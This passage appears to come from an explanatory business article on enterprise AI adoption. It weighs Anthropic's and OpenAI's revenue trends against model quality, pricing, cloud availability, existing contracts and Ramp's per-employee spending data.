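Quality may also explain the slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Opus models and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer. SpaceX's gains are harder to explain by quality, given Musk's own view of Grok 4.8.

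Price probably helped OpenAI. In the spring, Kharazian wrote in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that Codex did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost very little. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, so its low prices may not last. Price explains less of Anthropic's rise, because Anthropic overtook OpenAI while Codex was cheaper. Ramp found in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced adoption of either company's products.

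Anthropic's direct sales grew about as fast as its cloud sales, so cloud availability alone can't explain the jump in its revenue. Cloud availability may matter more for OpenAI, whose arrival on Amazon's cloud let it reach customers like Justin Copie's.

Existing contracts seem to have done little to stop companies from buying Claude. In January, 16% of Ramp's customers paid for both Anthropic and OpenAI, twice the share a year earlier, according to Kharazian. These companies made up about four-fifths of Anthropic's customers in the index. Most companies that bought Claude were adding it to OpenAI's products, so a salesperson didn't have to persuade them to cancel anything.

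Partners may have more influence on companies that have barely started using AI. Among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, which usually employ engineers who can connect a model themselves. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, although customer service teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

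The median business in Kharazian's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, compared with $10,200 in the top 1%. If partner programs help ordinary companies move from trials to daily use, spending at the median business should start to catch up. In October, median spending rose 6%, while spending in the top 1% rose 9%.
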